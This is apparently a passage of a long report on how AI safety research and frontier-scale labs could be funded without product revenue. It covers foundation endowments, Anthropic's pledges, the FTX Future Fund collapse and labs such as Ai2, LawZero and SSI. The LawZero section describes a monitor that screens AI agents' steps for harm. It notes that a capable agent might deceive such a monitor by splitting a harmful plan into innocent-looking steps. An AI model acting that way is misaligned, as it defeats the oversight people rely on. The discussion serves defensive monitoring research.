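The four Anthropic rows total about $248 billion, considerably more than the OpenAI Foundation's assets. But the largest, the founders' pledges, is also the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are not binding. Their value also changes with the share price. In late October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledged shares at the price private investors had last paid. Three weeks later the same shares were worth $112 billion, although the founders had not pledged any more of them.

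No one has set this money aside for AI research, either. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI. The founders could give their money to a new lab, but Dario Amodei has explained the pledge mainly as a response to concentrated wealth. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

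### How long the money would last

US private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so 5% is a convenient yardstick for what an endowment can spend and still last. For the OpenAI Foundation the sum is:

5% × $167 billion = about $8.4 billion a year

That is 44% of OpenAI's reported R&D spending of $19 billion in 2025, and 36% of Anthropic's $23 billion. An endowment would need $460 billion to produce $23 billion a year at a 5% payout rate. The OpenAI Foundation's assets and all the Anthropic pledges come to about $415 billion, so at that rate they could not quite support one frontier lab at early 2026 prices.

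A follower lab looks much more affordable. Staying a year behind Anthropic would take about $2.4 billion of research compute a year, leaving the foundation $6 billion for staff and everything else. If the lab stayed three months behind, compute would use up nearly the whole $8.4 billion.

The foundation could instead spend everything it has. At OpenAI's 2025 level of R&D, with no growth in either the bill or the assets, the money would last nearly nine years:

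$167 billion ÷ $19 billion a year = 8.8 years

That assumes a flat bill, which no frontier lab has had. If the bill tripled every year, the money would run out about halfway through the third year:

| Year | R&D bill ($bn) | Left at the end of the year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 148 |
| 2 | 57 | 91 |
| 3 | 171 | Nothing, after about six months |

Adding every Anthropic pledge would raise the fund from $167 billion to $415 billion but make it last only about ten months longer, because the fourth year alone would cost $513 billion. With costs growing this fast, the size of a fortune matters much less than how soon that growth slows.

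Assuming that R&D costs triple each year may be too pessimistic. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion, which implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. Adding revenue to cash burn gives total cash spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, a rise of about 80%. If R&D costs doubled each year instead, the foundation's $167 billion would last a little over three years. Anthropic's spending is evidence against slower growth, since its research compute grew nearly fivefold in a year.

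In the same projections, OpenAI expects to need $85 billion over two years beyond what its customers pay. The foundation's assets would cover that gap about twice over, but they would run out much sooner if they also had to replace customer revenue.

New giving could supplement these fortunes. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, KSL reports. That exceeds Anthropic's R&D spending for early 2026, but the money would also have to fund the donors' other causes, and funding a frontier lab would take more than half of it in the first year.

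### From shares to a compute contract

Companies that build data centres want cash or a commitment that their lenders will trust. The OpenAI Foundation cannot provide enough of either, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which do not yet trade publicly. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public but says it has not decided when to do so, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Until the shares are listed, the foundation would have to find private buyers or borrow against its stake to raise cash.

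Dividends from OpenAI are unlikely to help soon, because the company spends far more cash than it takes in and has no surplus to pay its owners. The Chronicle of Philanthropy compares the OpenAI Foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which uses its controlling stake in a drug company to fund research on a large scale, but that company is profitable. For now, the OpenAI Foundation can raise large sums only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

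Selling many shares would lower their price. Anthropic's public offering, the largest on record, raised $81.3 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's equity is worth 1.7 times that. The Anthropic pledges amount to about three billion shares, roughly three times as many as the company sold in its offering. Buyers might also wonder why the Foundation, which controls OpenAI, was selling its shares.

If the foundation sold its $140.2 billion of equity at an average of 20% below the price in its filing, it would raise $112 billion. At $19 billion a year, that would last 5.9 years instead of 7.4. Slower sales would lower the price less. To raise $8.4 billion in a year, it would have to sell about 1.6% of OpenAI at the filing's valuation, which private investors could probably absorb. The price effect is therefore a serious obstacle to matching the leading labs but a minor one to funding a follower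 lab.

Anthropic's donors also face a delay. Most shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the November offering, and the co-founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, with earlier release possible after certain results. Many employees expect to be unable to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. A lab that must reserve chips 12 to 18 months ahead could not yet plan on any of this money.

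US law would not force the OpenAI Foundation to give money away faster. Despite its name, it is a public charity, so it is exempt from two rules for private foundations: the 5% payout rule, and a rule that generally stops a foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, argues that it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring. If she is right, it can keep its whole stake and give away as much or as little as its board chooses. As a private foundation, it would have had to pay out more than $8 billion a year and probably sell part of its stake, unless it could use an exception.

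The people who would approve a sale also have a conflict of interest. In January 2026 all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. To fund a competing lab, they would have to sell the foundation's shares in OpenAI. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this overlap "does not speak to independent decision-making".

When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, regulators made them transfer their charitable assets to new institutions, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the insurers. Such a foundation could sell its shares without considering the effect on the company. The OpenAI Foundation would have to consider that effect because it also controls OpenAI. In return, it has a say over a frontier lab, which the Californian foundations did not have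 over their insurers. Its control cannot rest on a 26% stake alone, so it could perhaps sell many of its shares and remain in charge, though it would benefit less from any later growth.

Anthropic has separated money from control more explicitly. A special share gives its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, whatever the size of their own stakes. Sataua calculated that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. But a new lab funded by the founders' gifts would depend on the people running one of its competitors.

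### Wealth that rests on AI sales

A more basic objection is that the largest fortunes in the table, those of OpenAI and Anthropic, themselves depend on expected AI revenue. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn for its owners, so a lab funded by these fortunes would still depend indirectly on customers. Taylor made the same connection approvingly when he announced the restructuring, saying that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth.

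The objection is decisive if the endowment consists of shares in the lab it is meant to fund. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion is the value of its shares in a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of expected sales. If the foundation ordered OpenAI to stop selling products and offered to pay for its research instead, hardly anyone would buy the shares, and the foundation could no longer pay. For the same reason, an endowment of AI shares could keep up with a bill that triples only if investors expected sales to grow enormously.

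It is weaker when the money goes to a separate lab. If the foundation sold $8.4 billion of OpenAI shares and gave the cash to a new organisation, that organisation would have no customers to please, and the buyers of the shares would carry the risk that OpenAI's sales disappoint. But OpenAI would still be selling products, under owners who had just paid for a share of its profits, so the industry around the new lab would remain under commercial pressure. That may be enough for someone who wants one independent lab at or near the frontier, but it would do little to stop the leading labs from racing for customers.

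The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Gates and Lilly fortunes, because they came from software and medicines. But they are also smaller, and their owners have other plans for them. The Gates Foundation already gives away about $8 billion a year, mainly for health and development, so funding a frontier lab would mean taking money from that work.

Defenders of this kind of funding can reply that money already in the bank, unlike money a lab hopes to earn, does not depend on the lab's product decisions. Once investors have paid for their shares, they cannot ask for the cash back if the lab delays a release or withdraws a product. Enough cash could therefore free a lab from commercial pressure over those decisions, even if investors provided it in the hope of a profit.

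If any commercial lab could ignore its customers for a while, it would be Anthropic, which has both cash and unusual protection from its shareholders. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' special share insulate it from investor pressure, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

The reply is convincing for a single decision. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. Replacing all of it would have used 13% of the cash, and a delayed model would probably cost far less than that. Anthropic could afford to hold a model back for several months to finish safety tests.

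The company could not afford to give up customers altogether. Its contracts commit it to spending about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Even if it had kept all $107.3 billion from its November share sales, it would have had at most $238 billion, a little over half of what it owes. It signed those contracts expecting customers to pay for them, and it cannot cancel most of them, so a lab that wanted to live on its savings would have had to decide that before signing.

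According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is also not yet willing to slow down alone, despite its cash, although it will bring in outside evaluators whatever others do. He thinks the company understates what it would give up for safety. The prospectus is written for investors, so it may be a poor guide to what the founders would do in an emergency. But with $131 billion available, Anthropic is more likely to be held back from slowing down by competition, which a donation would not remove, than by an immediate need for money.

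The reply works better for a separate lab whose donors sell early. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, planned to press the OpenAI Foundation to spread its assets beyond OpenAI in case AI prices fall. Diversifying would also weaken the circularity, because a fund that had already swapped its AI shares for government bonds could still pay a lab if AI products stopped selling. But it would miss any further rise in AI shares, making it harder to keep up with the leading labs' costs. Tuna and Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, but the money for their causes still depends on Anthropic's share price for as long as the nonprofit holds the stake.

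## When donors' wealth depends on the boom: the FTX Future Fund and after

AI safety researchers have already lost one very large donor almost overnight. In February 2022 the charity of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if the team found enough good projects. The fund's interests included the safe development of AI, and it particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

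Few government agencies could match the fund's speed. Its first open round closed on 21 March, within a month of the launch, and drew about 1,700 applications for a team of four to assess. The team later wrote that it had only about 30 of the more complicated ones left to decide.

AI safety received a modest part of the money. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund gave about $20 million to AI safety projects between February and June 2022, and about $32 million over a somewhat longer period. The fund had planned to spend at least $100 million across all its causes that year.

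The whole Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

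Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them. Others had to return money they had already received. According to McAleese, this happened with many donations made after 11 August 2022, three months before the bankruptcy. US law lets a bankrupt company's estate reclaim certain payments made before it failed, so that the money can go to creditors. Gifts are especially exposed to such claims because the giver got nothing of equal value in exchange.

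The largest loss was money that nobody had yet received or been promised. The Future Fund was a major backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year, relative to what people in the movement had expected a year earlier. That annual loss is many times the total the fund gave to AI safety.

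### Why Anthropic kept its money

FTX's biggest contribution to an AI lab was a $500 million investment in Anthropic shares. It was part of the more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his associates had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, according to a New York Times report summarised in DeepLearning.AI's *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* (2022). That left about $30 million for all the others.

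The bankruptcy affected Anthropic differently from the grantees. FTX had bought shares in Anthropic, so the estate could recover money by selling them and did not need to ask Anthropic to return the cash. Anthropic therefore kept a sum equal to about 85% of its operating costs for 2023. The estate sold the stake in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and used the proceeds to help repay creditors. The shares were worth far more by the time of Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, which priced each 1% of the company at about $15 billion.

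Money from selling shares can therefore be safer for a lab than a grant, once the lab has received it. The lab keeps the cash even if the investor goes bankrupt, though it may have little say over who owns the shares next. A nonprofit lab would have to rely on grants, so it would be in a weaker position if its donor failed.

FTX is an extreme case because the business was fraudulent. When an honest donor's shares fall in value, grantees do not normally lose money they have already been paid. But a grantee waiting for next year's instalment is in much the same position whether the donor's fortune was stolen or has shrunk.

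### A few fortunes, mostly in technology

AI safety still depends on a few donors. McAleese estimated AI safety grants in 2024 at $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied nearly four-fifths of the three funders' total. Its grants would still have paid for only about a day of Anthropic's R&D in early 2026. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and originally from Facebook shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic.

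When the Future Fund collapsed, the fortune behind Good Ventures had also shrunk. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, the month FTX failed. Although one donor's business was in cryptocurrency and the other's was in social media, both became poorer at the same time because investors had turned against risky technology companies in general.

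The next wave of donors will be even more closely linked, since Anthropic's staff, its founders and its Public Benefit Fund all hold the same stock, whose value has swung sharply. In October 2026, before the company listed, some investors reportedly cut their valuation of it from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week. When trading began on 19 November, the opening share price again valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

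The shares then fell by more than a third in less than a week and regained all of it over the next eight days. The table shows what the roughly three billion shares that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have set aside or pledged were worth at these prices. The high and low come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the last price from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

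| 2026 | Share price | Value of the shares set aside or pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $248bn |
| 19 November, high | $115.10 | $344bn |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $221bn |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $362bn |

Between the first high and the low, the charitable money shrank by $123 billion, enough to fund more than five years of Anthropic's R&D at its early 2026 rate. Hardly any donors could have sold at the high, because most of their shares were still under the lock-up.

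Anthropic's rules could make its giving rise and fall even more sharply. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch has reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The fund would receive these extra shares only when each share was already worth more.

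### A $100 billion endowment in a crash

Consider a lab that costs $10 billion a year to run and has an endowment of $100 billion, with $80 billion in AI shares and $20 billion in government bonds. If neither its costs nor its investments change in value, it has ten years of funding. Now suppose that AI shares fall by 60%:

$80 billion × 0.4 + $20 billion = $52 billion

The lab now has 5.2 years of funding. How much it loses depends heavily on how the endowment is invested:

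| AI shares in the endowment | Value after the fall | Years of funding left |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $52bn | 5.2 |
| 50% | $70bn | 7.0 |
| 20% | $88bn | 8.8 |
| None | $100bn | 10.0 |

The bonds also let the lab avoid selling shares while prices are low. Suppose that share prices stay low for two years and then recover completely. If the lab covers those two years from its bonds, it keeps all its shares and has $80 billion after the recovery, enough for eight years. If it sells shares at the bottom instead, it must sell shares once worth $50 billion to raise $20 billion. After the recovery it would have $50 billion, counting the bonds, enough for only five years.

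A crash shortens a lab's funding by less time if the lab's spending is growing quickly. If annual spending doubled every year, $100 billion would last about 3.4 years and $52 billion about 2.6. A frontier lab would lose about ten months, because rising costs would soon have used up the money anyway. A crash is therefore most dangerous for a follower lab or research institute that has planned for a steady budget over a decade.

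The crash may also come when compute is cheapest. If investors lose confidence, some AI companies will cut their orders for chips and data centres or go bankrupt, and suppliers with idle machines will lower their prices. Compute makes up about half of a frontier lab's R&D bill, so halving its price would reduce the example lab's costs to $7.5 billion a year. A lab with $100 billion in cash could then run for more than 13 years, or buy far more capacity. The lab with $52 billion could run for just under seven years, and would have much less to spend on extra capacity while prices were low.

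But shares and compute prices will not always fall together. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists rising interest rates among investors' worries in November, because they could make data centres more expensive. A fall in shares caused by higher rates could leave a lab with less money and more expensive compute. The article also lists competition from cheaper open models. If customers switched to those, Anthropic's shares might drop while demand for chips stayed high. A slump of only a few days, like November's, is also too short to change the price of a long compute contract.

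### Donors who change their minds

A donor can also stop giving while still rich. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up a small part of its grants, including wild animal welfare and the possible moral status of AI systems. It kept funding mainstream AI safety research. Moskovitz explained that such grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money. The affected organisations had few other large funders, so the withdrawal was a serious loss for some of them.

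Elon Musk's pause in payments to OpenAI in 2017 had a similar effect on that lab. Both cases suggest that a funder can leave for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the research. A donor to a frontier lab would probably have more such reasons than most donors, since the lab would be politically controversial and its public statements might embarrass its backers.

### Donors who interfere

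There is much less evidence that donors have steered AI safety research or discouraged criticism of companies they own. They clearly have the opportunity, because researchers who might criticise Anthropic may depend on grants from its investors, founders or employees. Anthropic also funds AI policy work directly. According to Canelakes, it gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But none of this shows that a donor has asked anyone to change a finding or stay quiet.

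Self-censorship is harder to rule out, since it requires no instruction. The closest evidence is in the discussion below the Future Fund team's resignation letter. One commenter, who passed on former colleagues' complaints about how Bankman-Fried had run his earlier trading firm, said they had not spoken sooner because they feared making powerful enemies. Two people who had worked at the firm disputed parts of the account, though one of them thought it broadly right. This anecdote concerns criticism of a donor's conduct, so it is weak evidence about research. Still, people who depended on Bankman-Fried's money had a reason not to examine where it came from, and a lab funded by shares in AI companies would have a similar reason to go easy on those companies.

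Tuna and Moskovitz reduced one such conflict by giving up their personal stake in Anthropic. But the people who run the nonprofit that now holds the stake, and those who hope for its grants, still have some interest in the company's success.

### Remedies

The most direct protection against a donor's change of mind is an irrevocable transfer, in which the donor gives up the legal right to take the money back. Anthropic still owns the Public Benefit Fund, and the founders can revoke their pledges, so neither is an irrevocable transfer. An employee who puts Anthropic shares into a donor-advised fund has irrevocably given them to charity, but can still recommend which charity gets the proceeds, so no lab can count on them. To protect a lab, the donor would have to transfer the assets to the lab itself or to a trust bound to support it. Even then, the FTX case shows that creditors may be able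 to undo a gift if the donor goes bankrupt soon afterwards.

Selling the shares early protects against a crash. The donor can sell them and give cash, or give them to a charity that sells them at once. In the United States, the second option usually avoids most of the capital gains tax. If AI shares doubled, though, the endowment with 80% in them would grow to $180 billion, while one with 20% would reach only $120 billion. A donor who is optimistic about AI will find this hard to accept, but a lab that has promised five years of salaries should care more about avoiding ruin than about becoming richer. Moving the money into other companies' shares gives only partial protection, since the wider US stock market was also falling in November 2026.

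Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares just after the listing, according to The Straits Times. If the seven founders hold roughly equal stakes, that is between 1% and 2% of each sibling's stake. There is no indication that they sold to give the money away.

A lab could also limit how much it takes from any one donor. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, KSL reports. Suppose that five donors each pay $2 billion of the $10 billion bill. If one leaves, the lab loses a fifth of its income, which is painful but survivable, and no donor can easily dictate its research. But if all five hold AI shares and cut their gifts in line with a 60% fall in their value, the lab is left with $4 billion.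 The limit works only if the donors' fortunes have different sources, and very few people or foundations outside the AI industry could give $2 billion every year.

Finally, a donor could pay for compute in advance. If the example lab sells $15 billion of its AI shares before the crash and buys three years of compute, it avoids a 60% loss on those shares and saves $9 billion, nearly a year's funding. But if compute prices then halve, it will have overpaid by $7.5 billion, which cancels most of the saving. It also runs the risk that the supplier will fail in the crash or that the chips won't be worth using by the third year. If it had put the $15 billion into bonds instead, it would have avoided the same loss and could have bought the cheaper compute. Prepayment makes more sense when the donor would otherwise keep control of the money, or when compute is so scarce that even a lab with cash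 might not get any.

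## Labs without products today: Ai2, LawZero and Safe Superintelligence

Several AI labs already operate without income from products. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, gets most of its money from the fortune of one donor, who has died. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, started with grants from charities, and two governments have since promised it money. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a company funded by investors who have agreed to wait for their return. Of the three, only SSI has enough money to buy compute on anything like the scale of the leading labs.

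### Ai2 and the fully open model

Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and it has remained a nonprofit. Its best-known work is OLMo, a family of language models. Most developers of "open" models publish only the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but Ai2 also publishes the training data and code. A researcher who finds a worrying behaviour in OLMo can therefore search the training data for its origin, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

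Ai2's money first came from Allen's company, Vulcan, and then from his estate. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under his instructions, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia also back a five-year, $152 million project (about $30 million a year) at Ai2 to build open models for science. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of Google's weather models into an open climate tool (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

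These figures give a rough ceiling for Ai2's annual budget. If the Allen fund paid out 5% of its assets each year and gave all of it to Ai2, Ai2 would receive $155 million, or about $185 million with the science project. The fund also supports bioscience and environmental work, so Ai2's actual budget is probably well below that. Even $185 million is less than 1% of the $23 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on R&D in early 2026.

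With that money and roughly 200 staff, Ai2 releases a lot of work. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive from July 2023 to March 2026, counted more than 300 models and other releases during his tenure, with over 33 million downloads. In December 2026 the institute published an agent that searches for information and writes up what it finds. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that the agent has only 4 billion parameters (individual weights), few enough for other researchers to retrain it cheaply.

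Ai2 is not trying to match the best commercial models. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered those to be Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as of mid-November. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Chinese open models still outperform American ones. Ai2's general models are therefore probably further behind the leaders than the three months Epoch AI estimated for open models in 2025.

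Ai2 has lost some of its best people because of that distance. When Farhadi resigned, board chair Bill Hilf said Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI. Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic money. Microsoft soon hired Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo and helped lead the project for the National Science Foundation. It also hired Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's models for images and text, and Ai2's chief operating officer.

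Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. But people familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the Allen fund was replacing its general annual support with proposal-based funding, and that they expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over new open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy. If the unnamed sources are right, doubts about funding after 2026 helped drive out model builders whose current work was secure, which suggests that a lab can lose continuity even when its donor cancels no grants.

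The fund's reported preference is easy to defend, because its entire $3.1 billion would have paid for about seven weeks of Anthropic's R&D. A lab a year behind Anthropic would have spent it all on compute alone in little more than a year.

EleutherAI is one of the smaller labs, with a budget of under $3 million a year in early 2025. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network and two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Hundreds of volunteers help it study how models reach their decisions and maintain datasets and training software that many others use, including government agencies. It has the same staffing problem as Ai2. Stella Biderman, who runs it, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had hired her employees at three or four times their pay.

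### LawZero and the AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal professor whose research helped create modern AI, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Its first backers included the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risks, as well as Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

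LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would have no goals and take no actions, unlike the agents that leading companies increasingly sell, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as writing and running software. One use would be as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent carried out a step, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the step was harmful or deceptive, and the operator could block any step above a chosen level of risk.

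LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Customers pay for agents because agents finish tasks, so investors would have an obvious reason to ask LawZero to build one.

LawZero is now less clearly protected from government influence. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (about US$215 million), about seven times its starting grants. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero (2026) plans to use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing centre in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C.

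Ministers from both countries presented the grant as an investment in national strength as well as in safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. So far these national aims seem to have had a mild influence, affecting where LawZero puts its offices and machines. They could matter more if the research succeeded and LawZero wanted to give the system to foreign companies or rival governments. Having two public funders helps a little because neither can end the project alone, but losing one would remove about half the money.

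The agreement came 15 months after LawZero's launch, so public money can arrive fairly quickly when the sum is modest. The agreement would not pay for everything Bengio plans. He intends to demonstrate the method on open models first. He then hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to train Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models, because he believes a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors.

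If LawZero had to match Anthropic's final training runs, it might need up to half of that company's research compute, or about $6 billion a year at early 2026 spending. The whole Canadian and German commitment would cover less than 4% of one year's cost. The cost could be much lower, because a guardrail might need one large run instead of several, and LawZero could avoid the expensive first stage of training by starting from an open model.

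The drawback of starting from an open model is that, if open models are a few months behind, Scientist AI would be weaker than the newest agents when people understood those agents least. How much this matters depends on whether judging an action is easier than planning one. It often is. For example, someone who could not have written a program can notice that it deletes files without permission. But a very capable agent might spread a harmful plan over many steps that each look innocent. Bengio's requirement therefore seems too strict for ordinary mistakes but about right for deliberate deception, the danger that worries him most.

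The method is still unproven. In its September announcement, LawZero described what Scientist AI "is expected to" do for today's leading models, so the two governments were funding a research programme rather than a working guardrail.

### SSI's patient investors

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI more capable than people in almost every field. It has said it will sell nothing until it has built one, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

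Investors have put more money into this plan than any charity has given an AI lab. SSI raised $1 billion within four months and was valued at about $32 billion by April 2025. Nvidia invested in July 2026. The companies did not disclose the amount, but Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion for the investment and $8 billion for SSI's total funding. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion. The $8 billion total fits better with The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian report that SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia's investment.

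SSI can spend nearly all of its $8 billion on compute. It had about 20 employees in early 2025 and just over 50 by August 2026. If its R&D spending per employee, excluding compute, matched Anthropic's, that spending would total $60 million to $105 million a year. The $8 billion would then pay for more than three years of research compute at the level of a follower lab a year behind Anthropic, or about eight months at Anthropic's own early 2026 level.

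Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an "age of scaling", when more data and chips were enough, to an "age of research", when progress depends on new ideas, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). If he is right, a small lab with a better idea could catch up with much richer ones. But even SSI has decided it needs far more machines to test its ideas. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*. SSI had been using Google's chips, and expects Nvidia's money and hardware to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

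Investors expect a very large return in exchange for years without sales. Someone who bought shares at the $32 billion valuation and hopes for ten times their money needs SSI to be worth $320 billion, or more if it issues new shares. SSI could hardly reach that value without eventually selling something. Nvidia may benefit from its investment sooner. Globes expects SSI to spend much of that money on Nvidia's processors.

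Globes reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said that SSI would launch its first model within days. Singh, writing in late October, did not mention a launch. SSI has gone longer without revenue than OpenAI did after it took investors' money in 2019, but it may find it harder to raise more if it still has nothing to show.

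SSI has also been secretive. In its first two years it gave no public demonstration, and Nvidia saw its research only through what the two companies called "rare access". Outsiders cannot measure how far its models are from the best ones, or check whether they are safer. A lab with customers at least has to let people use its models. Ai2 publishes nearly everything, so other safety researchers can build on its work even though its models are weaker.

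SSI is the richest of a wider group of new AI labs. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", AI research companies founded over a two-year period, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. If the count includes SSI, the other 28 raised an average of about $540 million each.

Most of these companies have not promised to stay out of the market, and many may lack products only because they are young. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and already offers a service for customising models. A start-up can also run short of money before it finds customers. According to Mint, Arcee AI spent much of its remaining cash on a single 33-day training run in late 2025. The run succeeded, but a safety-focused lab would not want its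 survival to depend on one experiment.

### What each budget can buy

The gap between these labs and Anthropic is easier to see in time than in dollars. At Anthropic's early 2026 rate of R&D spending, each sum would have lasted roughly this long:

| Source of money | Amount | Time it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, one year's budget | Under $3m | About an hour |
| LawZero, starting grants | $30m | Half a day |
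| Ai2, five-year science project | $152m | Two and a half days |
| LawZero, promised public money | About $215m | Three and a half days |
| SSI, all reported funding | $8bn | Four months |
| All 29 neolabs | $23bn | One year |

Anthropic has between 100 and 10,000 times as much to spend each year as the grant-funded labs. SSI could come within a factor of ten of Anthropic's annual budget if it spent its money over three years.

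A few million dollars a year pays for a team that studies models other people have trained. The team can look for the internal causes of a behaviour, build tests, and maintain shared tools. With tens of millions or more, a lab can train its own models and control what goes into them. For example, Ai2's researchers could train two versions of a small model on slightly different data and see whether one becomes more deceptive, which nobody can do with another company's finished model. LawZero's new money should let it test an unusual design at moderate size, and SSI's billions could take one much closer to the frontier. Only a lab that trains the most capable models can decide how they are made, or study them without waiting for another developer to share them.

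Falling costs could narrow these gaps. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in early 2025 to have spent about $6 million training a model that rivalled much more expensive ones. Ai2 or LawZero could afford that. But the figure probably covers only the final training run, and a richer lab can use the same savings to train a larger model.

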